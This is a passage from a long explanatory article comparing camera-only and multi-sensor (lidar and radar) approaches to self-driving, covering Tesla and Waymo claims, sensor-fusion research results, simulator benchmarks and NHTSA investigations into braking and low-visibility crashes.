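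Lidar labels help a network learn to use clues in the picture, such as the point where a tyre meets the road. By the data processing inequality, however, they cannot help it recover details of a scene that the picture doesn't contain. If fog completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, the label still records a person there, but the network can learn only how often people stand in fog.

Tesla reconstructs scenes from its fleet's videos, which reduces its need for lidar labels, but it has still bought lidar. Luminar, an American lidar maker, told investors in 2024 that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer in the first quarter. Lidar would make sense for checking the distances a camera system estimates, and the purchases don't contradict Tesla's claim, which is about the sensors in the cars it sells.

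Sterling Anderson uses the teaching argument to support lidar in customers' cars. He is chief product officer at General Motors and led the team that delivered Tesla Autopilot, according to GM's company biography *Sterling Anderson*. He co-founded the driverless-lorry company Aurora in 2017. In an interview with The Verge on 27 October 2026, which 凤凰网's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026) reported in Chinese, he said that a car with cameras alone will run into trouble in some situations because of physics. He pointed out that cameras cannot see through dense fog or measure speed instantly, as radar can. He also argued that radar is cheap and that insisting on removing it is an odd article of faith.

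He said that lidar's wavelength is close to that of visible light, so engineers can train it together with the cameras and improve the system faster. That is a good reason to put lidar on development cars but a weaker reason to put it on every car, since a few hundred vehicles can produce a great many labels. A whole fleet with lidar would, however, also measure the rare objects that a few hundred cars never encounter. His points about fog and speed do apply to every car. GM has a commercial interest in them, as it plans to sell a Cadillac Escalade IQ with cameras, radar and lidar for the 2028 model year.

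GM intends that car to keep driving on the motorway while its driver sleeps. It would give notice before it needed the driver back, perhaps with a countdown of about ten minutes, and would leave the motorway and park if nobody responded. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes, and over that distance it would have to detect any debris without the driver's help.

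## Whether adding lidar and radar makes a trained driver better

General Motors wants lidar and radar on cars that allow the driver to sleep. Musk, however, wrote in August 2025 that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", according to Teslarati. He was replying to Uber's chief executive and gave no figures. In 2021 he had raised the same problem with Tesla's radar, asking which sensor to believe when two disagree. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade him to keep radar and that he overruled them.

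In the same post, Musk said sensor contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. By February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven autonomously on an expanding network of freeways. Disagreement between sensors therefore doesn't keep a car off the highway, though it may make the engineering harder.

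Musk's complaint about radar is better founded. From 100 metres away, a road sign 5 metres up is less than 3 degrees above a radar's line of sight, and where the road dips it can be straight ahead, so an older radar could easily mistake it for a stopped car. In 2016 Tesla announced a partial remedy, a list of places where the radar reported an obstacle but drivers passed safely. Such a list can't cover a newly built sign, and it could make the car ignore a lorry stopped beneath an old one. When Karpathy defended the removal of radar in 2021, his examples included a car that slowed needlessly at a bridge and a radar that lost track of the vehicle ahead when that vehicle braked hard.

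### Where a fused system settles a disagreement

Engineers can combine sensors at three stages of processing, and the answer to Musk's question depends on the stage.

Early fusion merges raw measurements before any network interprets them, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the pixel it falls on. The network then has no separate camera and lidar results to reconcile, but the method depends heavily on aligning the two sensors' measurements. If the camera takes its picture 50 milliseconds after the laser hits a car crossing at 15 metres per second, the car has moved 75 centimetres in between. That is 50 pixels at a distance of 30 metres in the example camera, so some of the car's lidar points get the colour of the road behind it. Better timing, or a correction for the movement, would prevent this.

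In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own branch of the network, and the network combines their features partway through, for example in a shared bird's-eye grid or through attention. The weights learned in training determine how much the network relies on each sensor when they disagree. The network can learn to favour lidar in the dark and the camera for the colour of a traffic light. Engineers don't write a rule for which sensor to trust, and it is hard to check what rule the network has learned.

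In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, which produces a list of objects, and a separate program compares the lists. Musk's question applies best to this design, because the program needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts. A disagreement can also be informative. If the camera detects a stop sign in a shop window and the lidar finds only a flat pane of glass there, the sign is probably a reflection.

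The rule does not have to pick the same winner every time. Take the invented radar from the earlier example, which detects 90 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of clear moments. Its alarm multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.9/0.001, or 900. If the camera reports a clear road, the odds are multiplied by the share of obstacles that the camera misses in the current conditions. With an obstacle present 1 time in 10,000, and errors that are independent between the sensors, a radar alarm combined with a clear camera report gives these results:

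| Camera's current condition | Obstacles it misses | Chance that the obstacle is real | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009% | Drive on |
| Some glare | 1 in 100 | 0.09% | Drive on, narrowly |
| Heavy glare | 1 in 10 | 0.9% | Brake |
| Blinded | All | 8% | Brake |

Braking is worthwhile when the chance of an obstacle exceeds 0.1 per cent, because a crash is 1,000 times as bad as braking. The car should therefore believe the camera if it misses fewer than about 1 obstacle in 90, and believe the radar otherwise. Musk's rule, which is to always believe vision, gives the right decision in the first two rows of the table and the wrong one in the last two. To do better, a system has to estimate how well its cameras are working at that moment, which is itself hard.

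### How training can waste a sensor

An extra sensor can make a trained network worse, though it would never do so for an ideal driver. Suppose a network adds up the evidence from a camera branch and a lidar branch and converts the total into a probability that an obstacle is present. For each example, training adjusts both branches in proportion to the gap between that probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if an obstacle is present and 0 if not. If an obstacle is present and the network gives a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.5. The lidar branch learns quickly because an upright cluster of points is easy to recognise, and the probability soon reaches 0.99. The gap is now 0.01, so the camera branch gets a fiftieth of its initial correction, even if it still recognises obstacles poorly.

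Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) measured this kind of loss in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, using networks trained to identify the action in short video clips. A network given only the pictures was right 72.6 per cent of the time, and adding the sound lowered this to about 71 per cent. They attributed the drop to two causes. A network with more inputs has more capacity to memorise its training examples, and it starts memorising different inputs at different times, so no single training schedule suits them all. When they weighted each input's training signal by how well the network was still generalising from that input, accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, which shows that the sound contained useful information that ordinary training had not used.

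Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical explanation in *Modality Competition*. They proved that, in a simplified network with a separate branch for each input, joint training can cause the network to learn from only some of its inputs. The other branches then contribute almost nothing.

A network trained this way is also fragile, because it relies on the sensor that was easiest to learn from. If mud covers the lidar, the camera branch has to do a job it never learned properly. Developers can reduce the problem by blanking out a sensor at random during part of training. Musk's warning is therefore legitimate as a point about training, but it is more a reason to train a multi-sensor system carefully than to remove its sensors.

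### False braking after Tesla removed radar

Needless braking continued after Tesla began selling Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021. It should have largely disappeared if conflicts between radar and cameras were the main cause. On 16 February 2022, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into sudden braking in an estimated 416,000 of these cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints, about one for every 1,200 cars, and no crashes or injuries. By May, NHTSA (2022) had told Tesla that it held 758 reports, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182.

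The investigation covered 695,000 vehicles by the time it closed on 29 June 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The complaints described cars that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing in the lane ahead. Sina Finance (2026) reported that Tesla released software updates for the problem in early 2022, and that the number of reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026. NHTSA found that the slowing did not shift cars sideways in their lanes or bring the vehicles behind close enough to cause collisions. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that this did not rule out a safety defect.

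The complaints show that cars without radar also brake for obstacles that aren't there. They do not show that removing radar made the problem worse, because the cars were not compared with similar ones that had radar, and some cars from the 2021 model year still had it. Reports later fell although the cars kept the same sensors, which supports Tesla's view that this was a software problem. Some of the fall may be because owners got used to the braking or stopped reporting it. Software set to require stronger evidence before braking will brake needlessly less often, but it may also miss more real obstacles. Those misses would rarely appear in the complaints, because owners are unlikely to report an obstacle that the car missed but the driver avoided.

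### LEAD: the same driver with different sensors

The most direct way to measure a sensor's value is to train the same driving network with and without it, then let each version drive. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network learned from sensor data to imitate a rule-based expert, which drove for 73 hours with perfect knowledge of the simulated world. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the network's own steering and braking determined what its sensors recorded next.

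The tests used two sets of routes. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around a difficult situation such as another car cutting in. Longest6 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. In Bench2Drive, the penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes its route but does both scores 42.

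The network combined lidar and camera data through feature-level fusion. A separate small network processed up to 75 detections from each of the four radars and passed a list of objects directly to the part that plans the route. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version three times, and the figures after ± show how much the results varied.

| Sensors | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes without an offence | Longest6 score |
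|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras all round | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 79.5% | 43 ± 1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6% | 52 ± 7 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 85.3% | 52 ± 1 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 84.3% | 54 ± 5 |
| All three, cameras covering only 140° | 94.7 ± 0.7 | 82.1% | 57 ± 3 |
| The same with a larger image network | 95.2 ± 0.3 | 86.8% | 62 ± 1 |
| Expert with perfect knowledge | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |

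Adding either lidar or radar reduced the share of failed Bench2Drive routes from 20.5 per cent to about 14.5 and raised the Longest6 score by 9 points. Radar, which Musk had Tesla turn off, helped as much as lidar in this test. Adding both was hardly better than adding one, which suggests that they supplied much the same missing information, probably direct measurements of distance or speed.

The study also offers some support for Tesla's camera-only approach. The previous version of the driver, which used cameras and lidar, scored 83.5 on Bench2Drive and 23 on Longest6. The new camera-only version scored 91.6 and 43, so better training examples, more data and a better design more than made up for the loss of lidar. A larger image network also added about 5 points on Longest6, roughly half the gain from adding both lidar and radar.

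The test may understate the value of lidar and radar because of how the expert drove. Nguyen and colleagues wanted examples that a network with cameras could follow, so they made the expert ignore road users that the cameras could not see in the current weather and light. The training data therefore contained few if any cases of braking for a pedestrian whom only the lidar or radar could detect, and a network trained to imitate the expert had little chance to learn to do so.

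### AppleVLM: deleting the lidar

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *AppleVLM*. Their driver, also tested in CARLA, uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text. Its inputs are images from four cameras, lidar data and a written instruction such as "turn right". The network uses attention to combine camera and lidar features at several points. On the LangAuto routes, the driver scored 59.2 with all its inputs, 33.6 without lidar and 29.8 without camera images. Removing lidar also reduced route completion from 67 to 55 per cent.

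At face value, lidar added 26 points. But Han and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the driver after removing each input. Without retraining, the test measures how much the finished system depends on an input, rather than how much driving requires it. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a car 50 metres away by averaging a lidar reading with an error of 5 centimetres and a camera estimate with an error of 5 metres. The most accurate weighted average gives the camera a weight of about 1 in 10,000. If someone then sets the lidar reading to zero, the system places the car half a centimetre away. If they instead retrain the system without lidar, the camera's weight rises to 1 and the error is 5 metres.

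In another experiment, Han and colleagues turned the two side cameras outward by 30 degrees without retraining TransFuser, an older driving network that uses cameras and lidar. Its route completion fell from 74 per cent to 21.5 per cent. The turned cameras recorded about as much of the street as before, so the network failed mainly because the pictures no longer matched those it had learned from.

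The design of the network matters as much as which sensors it uses. Han and colleagues replaced the part of their driver that processes sensor data with parts from other systems. With the part from BEVFormer, which was designed for cameras alone, the driver scored 37.6. With the parts from TransFuser and LMDrive, both designed for cameras and lidar, it scored 33.1 and 29.8. With their own design, which also uses cameras and lidar, it scored 52.6.

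### PRIX: cameras alone on recorded drives

Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PRIX*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their driver plans from camera images and the car's own speed and acceleration. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real drives. The driver receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds, and a program checks the plan against what the other road users did in the recording. The score rises with progress, comfort and a safe distance, and it drops sharply for a collision or for leaving the road.

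| Driver | Sensors | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 88.1 |
| PRIX | Cameras | 87.8 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | Cameras | 86.6 |
| GoalFlow | Cameras and lidar | 85.7 |
| TransFuser | Cameras and lidar | 84.0 |
| UniAD | Cameras | 83.4 |
| Hydra-MDP | Cameras and lidar | 83.0 |

PRIX scores within 0.3 points of the best camera-and-lidar planner in the table and higher than the others. It also runs faster than DiffusionDrive, producing 57 plans a second compared with 45. Its training affected its score far more than the lack of lidar did. When Wozniak and colleagues trained it only to copy human routes, it scored 70.4. Training it to also locate other road users and mark out the road surface raised the score by 17 points. The labels for those extra tasks usually come from lidar, so the result also supports using lidar to prepare training data.

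However, NAVSIM is a weak test of sensing. Nguyen and colleagues report that a network given only the car's own motion, with no sensor data about the road, scores 65.6 on it, while the human drivers in the recordings score 94.5. The network can reach more than two-thirds of the human score because most of the time the car can continue roughly as it was going. Wozniak and colleagues themselves name bad weather, hidden objects and sensor failure or misalignment as weaknesses of a camera-only design, and they say lidar remains important for robustness.

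### When a good plan is not good driving

In an open-loop test such as NAVSIM, the driver's mistakes don't accumulate. If a plan drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the test ends before the car has to recover. In a closed-loop test, the car starts its next plan from the new position. AD-MLP, a blind network that plans from the car's own motion, did well on older open-loop tests, but in the closed-loop Bench2Drive simulator it scored 18 and completed no route without an offence.

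*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for drivers tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned and the human route, had no reliable relation to closed-loop scores. The NAVSIM score matched them much more closely. Across eight drivers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test, where 1 means identical order.

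That agreement does not hold for small differences like the one between PRIX and DiffusionDrive. Two of the eight drivers, WoTE and Hydra-NeXt, scored 88.3 and 88.6 on NAVSIM, also 0.3 points apart, but 61.7 and 73.9 in the simulator. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow. Wang and colleagues also note that the eight drivers differ in their sensors, image networks and training data, and that the same driver's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points from run to run. PRIX's result therefore shows that cameras suffice for good four-second plans in recorded scenes, but not that the car would drive as well as one with lidar.

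### The strongest camera-only drivers of 2026

Camera-only drivers have also improved quickly in closed-loop tests. *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) trained a small network to reproduce the internal results of a far larger driver, built around a language model with 7 billion parameters, and to learn from recorded routes. The small network scored 80.6 on Bench2Drive, against the original's 77.7, and ran three times as fast. SimLingo, a camera-only driver from 2025 with much more training data, had reached 85.9. The camera-only version in LEAD scored 91.6, higher than both, so here too the training made a larger difference than lidar or radar.

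*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent support for Tesla's view. The researchers started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that uses forward cameras and could keep its lane but not turn at junctions. They left openpilot's vision network unchanged, gave the system a route to follow and retrained about 5 per cent of its parameters. The final training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. They tested the system in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings and renders what the cameras would record along the car's new path. Its average score over 433 scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.377 to 0.907, and it came third in an international competition run by the chipmaker Nvidia.

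The cameras and the vision network were the same before and after, so the visual information was already there and the system lacked the training to use it. Part of the gain came from giving the system a route, but the result is still close to what Elluswamy means when he calls self-driving an AI problem.

The car still scored zero in about 35 of the 433 scenes (8 per cent), mostly for causing a collision or leaving the road. A simple rule limited its speed according to the camera's estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, the number of scenes in which it caused a collision with a vehicle in front rose from 15 to 76. With the rule, many of the remaining collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic at junctions. In nearly all of those where the human driver's timing was known, the car had moved off earlier than the human, typically by 2 seconds. This looks more like bad judgement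 than poor distance measurement, though the experiment included no lidar for comparison. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for a car that pulled out early.

### What the simulators leave out

None of these tests comes close to the conditions in which lidar and radar should matter most. Bench2Drive has 23 weather settings, and CARLA can darken the sky, wet the road and add fog. But CARLA doesn't simulate the mud and grease that can blind real cameras, so it makes cameras look better than they are.

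The same simulator also makes radar look better than it is. CARLA produces radar data by tracing straight lines to the surfaces in view, so the radar gets no stray echoes from guard rails and measures the height of a bridge correctly. This removes the false alarms Musk complained about. LEAD's 9-point gain from radar was therefore measured with radar data and camera images that were both unusually clean, and nobody can say whether it is too high or too low.

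The drivers tested in simulators are also still far from good enough. In LEAD, the best version committed an offence on 13 per cent of routes 150 metres long. These routes are deliberately difficult, but a driverless car has to get through such situations almost every time. In a simulated town left out of its training data, the driver with cameras, lidar and radar scored 4 out of 100 on a measure adjusted for distance, compared with 15 when the training included that town. A rule-based expert with perfect knowledge scored 58.5. At this level, most failures come from what the network has not learned, so more data or a better design can easily make more difference than an extra sensor.

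Dolgov's safety curve flattens much later, and a network that fails one route in eight is still on the steep part. The experiments support Tesla's view of how much better training can improve camera-only driving, but they provide little evidence of where that improvement stops.

### Waymo's unpublished comparison

Waymo is in a much better position to find out, because its system already drives without a human. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far worse when Waymo removed sensors in training, which is the closest thing to a public result from a working driverless system. But Waymo has not published the figures, how it measured visibility, or whether it retrained each model after removing a sensor. Better visibility also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, since the extra objects detected might not have changed how the car drove.

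Waymo says in its account of ten lessons from driving that more than 200 million miles have made it clear that safe driverless service at scale needs more than cameras. Those miles alone can't establish this, because Waymo's cars drove them with all three kinds of sensor and there are no camera-only Waymo cars to compare them with. Thirumalai made a more modest claim in Fortune (2025), calling lidar and radar "an additional safety net". They can be worth having for that purpose even if cameras are sufficient almost all the time.

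Waymo could run the missing experiment. It drives tens of billions of miles a week in simulation, and its simulated traffic reacts to the car, as a closed-loop test requires. It could train one version of its driver with all the sensors and another from scratch with cameras alone, give both the same amount of data and computing power, and compare their collision rates by day, at night, in fog and in low sun. The test would be convincing only if the simulated cameras had the glare and dirt that Waymo's real ones have recorded. If the camera-only version matched the full one on clear days but not in harder conditions, the results would measure the level at which Dolgov says the curve flattens.

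## What happens when the cameras fail

A car that loses its view of the road has to detect the loss, then slow down or warn a driver while there is still room to stop. Until it stops, it also needs another way to find its lane and any obstacles. A car can do any one of these things and still crash. Good brakes do not help if it detects fog too late, and a car that detects the fog at once but has no other way to steer may have to stop in its lane. The evidence the American regulator has gathered about Tesla mostly concerns detection and warning, while the argument over lidar and radar is mostly about what the car can use to drive after its cameras fail.

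### Why a blind camera can resemble an empty road

A network that detects no car ahead gives the same output whether the lane is empty or dust hides the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a busy motorway there is a car within 90 metres ahead half the time. In clear air the network misses one car in 10,000, so when it reports an empty lane, the lane is almost certainly empty. In thick dust it misses nine cars in ten, and a report of an empty lane is wrong 47 per cent of the time. To tell these two cases apart, the system needs an estimate of how well its cameras are working.

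Engineers call the function that makes this estimate "degradation detection". It gets some of its evidence from the pictures themselves. Software can count pixels at maximum brightness to detect direct glare, and measure blur to detect a dirty lens. On a marked road it can also check how far ahead it still finds the lane dashes. American dashes repeat about every 12 metres, so if the software finds them at 12, 24 and 36 metres and none beyond, visibility is probably about 40 metres. But the dashes can also disappear at a crest, under snow or where the paint has worn off, and on an unlit road everything beyond the headlights is black even in clear air.

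These checks can show that the view is poor, but not what the fog or dust hides. Earlier frames help only with vehicles that the software has already detected.

A sensor that works on a different physical principle gives more direct evidence. If a radar detects a vehicle 50 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can count such conflicts. If the radar tracks 20 vehicles in a minute and the cameras confirm only 13, the cameras are probably missing about a third of the traffic. Twenty vehicles are too few to reveal a miss rate of 1 in 90, the rate at which the car in the earlier example should start to rely on its radar.

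A lidar can also check itself at short range, because the road should return an echo from every beam that points down at it. Missing echoes may mean that something has blocked or absorbed the laser light, but a wet road can also cause them by reflecting the pulses away from the car.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The best evidence of how well a camera-only car detects a degraded view comes from NHTSA's investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Tesla introduced its system for detecting degraded camera views when it began removing radar in mid-2021, and sent it to existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

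| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla on FSD kills a pedestrian in poor visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts to develop an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, prompted by four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, with nine crashes and six further incidents to examine |
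| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that these analyses usually take no more than 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2.4 million in the first phase, according to NHTSA's summary for the new phase. The estimate includes every Tesla in the United States that has ever run the software, whether or not the car uses it now.

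The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. In the cases that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Radar easily detects a moving vehicle ahead in the same lane, but older radar of the kind Tesla removed may ignore a stopped one. NHTSA's summaries do not state whether the vehicles ahead were moving, so they are not enough to determine how many of these crashes radar would have prevented.

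Tesla estimated that its updated degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the update. In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or to which cars. It has since asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

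The investigation shows that Tesla's degradation detection can fail in ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and calculating one also requires the distance driven, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to supply month by month. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. But crash reports also omit every occasion on which the system recognised fog in time and the driver took over.

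### "Radar Saves Us"

In its July letter, NHTSA demanded the emails and meeting notes about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", along with the supporting technical reports, the test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to design changes. Tesla had submitted the document in response to an earlier NHTSA letter of November 2024. The agency considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a vision-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes.

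The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That is possible, but the title would also fit an engineer's argument for keeping radar, or a set of radar recordings that Tesla used as a reference to improve its cameras. Even if Electrek is right, a list of crashes that radar prevented would not show whether radar made the cars safer overall, because it would leave out the needless braking that radar caused.

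Musk wrote in private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone, and that ordinary radar added more noise than signal. Lambert answers that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Musk's statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that cameras already capture enough information, unless he meant that the improvement would be too small to matter.

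Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash.

### From an alert to the brakes

A driver-assistance system can respond to a poor view by handing control back to the driver, but the handover takes time. The table applies the stopping formula to a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The delays for the two drivers are assumptions.

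| Who brakes | Delay | Distance needed | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 0.5 s | 90 m | 3 s |
| An attentive driver | 1.5 s | 120 m | 4 s |
| A driver who has to look up first | 2.5 s | 150 m | 5 s |

An alert two seconds before impact is almost useless. The attentive driver would brake for half a second and still hit the obstacle at about 27 metres per second, and the driver who has to look up would not brake at all. A useful alert has to come when the view deteriorates, before the software can detect whether there is anything to hit.

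The earlier a system alerts the driver, the more often the alert is needless. Suppose the view is dangerously poor in one minute out of 1,000, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of clear ones. The driver then gets about 11 false alerts for every true one, and will probably learn to ignore the alerts. This may be why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies behind the change. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real cases as a result.

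NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know they had to step in. In its letter, it lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who had posted that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements is more likely to fall in the last row of the table.

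Software that slows the car as the view gets worse avoids the handover, and a driverless car has no alternative. Tesla's December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, cited in NHTSA's letter, list improved camera cleaning and better handling of blocked cameras. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that the newest version, V15, released in November, adjusts speed control in bad weather, and that Musk endorsed an owner's account of driving in fog. The article, dated 5 December, also treats the NHTSA investigation as current. It is weak evidence because it gives no speeds and carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information. To be adequate, such a change must make the car drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

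### Mud, raindrops and sun on a real car

Some failures in bad conditions come from the software's training rather than a lack of light. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this on a Volkswagen Passat at 20 kilometres per hour. The car drove along a 450-metre public street with no lane markings, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. A program altered the sensor data before they reached the driving software, for example by adding fog, glare, blur or noise. The researchers collected 41 kinds of disturbance for cameras and 31 for lidar, and on the street they used those the program could compute fast enough while the car was moving.

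One study tested two driving systems. One was a small neural network that turned each camera picture directly into a steering command. The other used lidar and fixed rules to remove the points on the ground, group the rest into obstacles and steer around them. With artificial sun glare, the camera car finished its route at a mild setting but ran wide in a bend at the three strongest. With artificial fog, the lidar car collided at all three strengths. The comparison does not show which sensor is better, because the two systems also used different software.

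The researchers also ran the same disturbances on recorded data. None of the five that most disturbed the camera network's steering on the recording were among the five that most often made the car fail on the street. One kind of random noise left 96 per cent of the lidar detections intact, yet the car failed at every strength of that noise, probably because parked cars briefly vanished from the software's map, which barely changes the average. In its investigation, NHTSA has asked Tesla for its detector's hits and misses on test data, but good scores there would not establish that the car drives safely when the view is poor.

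Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network on a mix of ordinary and artificially disturbed images and tested it in bad real-world conditions, with three runs in each. The table gives the number of runs in which the car drove the whole street.

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
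| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network used the same camera behind the same dirty windscreen, so the pictures still contained enough information to steer by. This is good evidence for Tesla's view. The artificial disturbances did not have to look realistic. However, the network had learned only this one street, controlled only the steering, and drove at little more than cycling speed. The edge of a street and a row of parked cars fill much of the picture, so mud rarely hides them completely. Mud can easily hide a distant pedestrian, though, and retraining cannot recover that missing information.

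### Something else to drive by

In his August talk, Dolgov described a Waymo that returned to its depot with a branch over one of its cameras. A branch is fairly easy to detect because part of the picture stops changing while the car moves. It also blocks only one camera, and a neighbouring camera may cover some of the same view. The example shows the value of spare sensors, but the spare could have been another camera. Fog and dust, however, degrade all the cameras at once, and a low sun affects every camera that faces it. Electrek reports that moisture can also condense inside Tesla's camera housings in cold or humid weather, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

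A camera-only car that loses its forward view can still use its memory of the road it has just seen, measurements of its speed and steering, and perhaps side cameras that show the lane lines next to it. These may be enough to keep it in its lane while it brakes, but not to detect a stationary car within its stopping distance on a motorway.

According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dolgov sees having several kinds of sensor as more than a failsafe. Waymo's cars use all of them all the time. Another approach reserves one sensor as a safeguard. In this design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally drives, and a monitor switches to a backup controller when it detects danger. The monitor and backup must be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

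Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on a small indoor rover. A neural network steered it along a 20-metre corridor. The monitor and backup ran on the same chip but in a separate compartment, which the network's software could not reach. Only the network's compartment received the camera images. The monitor and backup used lidar alone, because lidar readings can be interpreted without a neural network.

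The guard followed a few fixed rules. As the nearest obstacle came closer, it limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the guard ordered a stop within a tenth of a second, the time between lidar scans. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the guard limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover still reached the end.

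The experiment did not test what happens when a camera fails, because the camera only read a code that marked the end of the corridor and the network also steered by lidar distances. The guard would also be harder to build for a car. A car travelling at 30 metres per second has to react to obstacles 90 metres away, where a piece of debris returns two or three lidar points on average. A rule sensitive enough to stop for those points would also stop for road spray or false echoes from fog. Simple rules would work much better in a city, where cars stop in a much shorter distance, so the obstacles that matter are closer and return far more points.

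### Two systems that fail together

A guard is useful only if it does not fail at the same moments as the system it watches. Suppose that each of two systems misses an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases, since 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000. If they are not independent, the chance is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

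where p is the chance that each one fails and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together.

| Correlation | Both systems fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 100 million cases |
| 0.0001 | once in 50 million |
| 0.001 | once in 9 million |
| 0.01 | once in a million |
| 0.1 | once in 100,000 |

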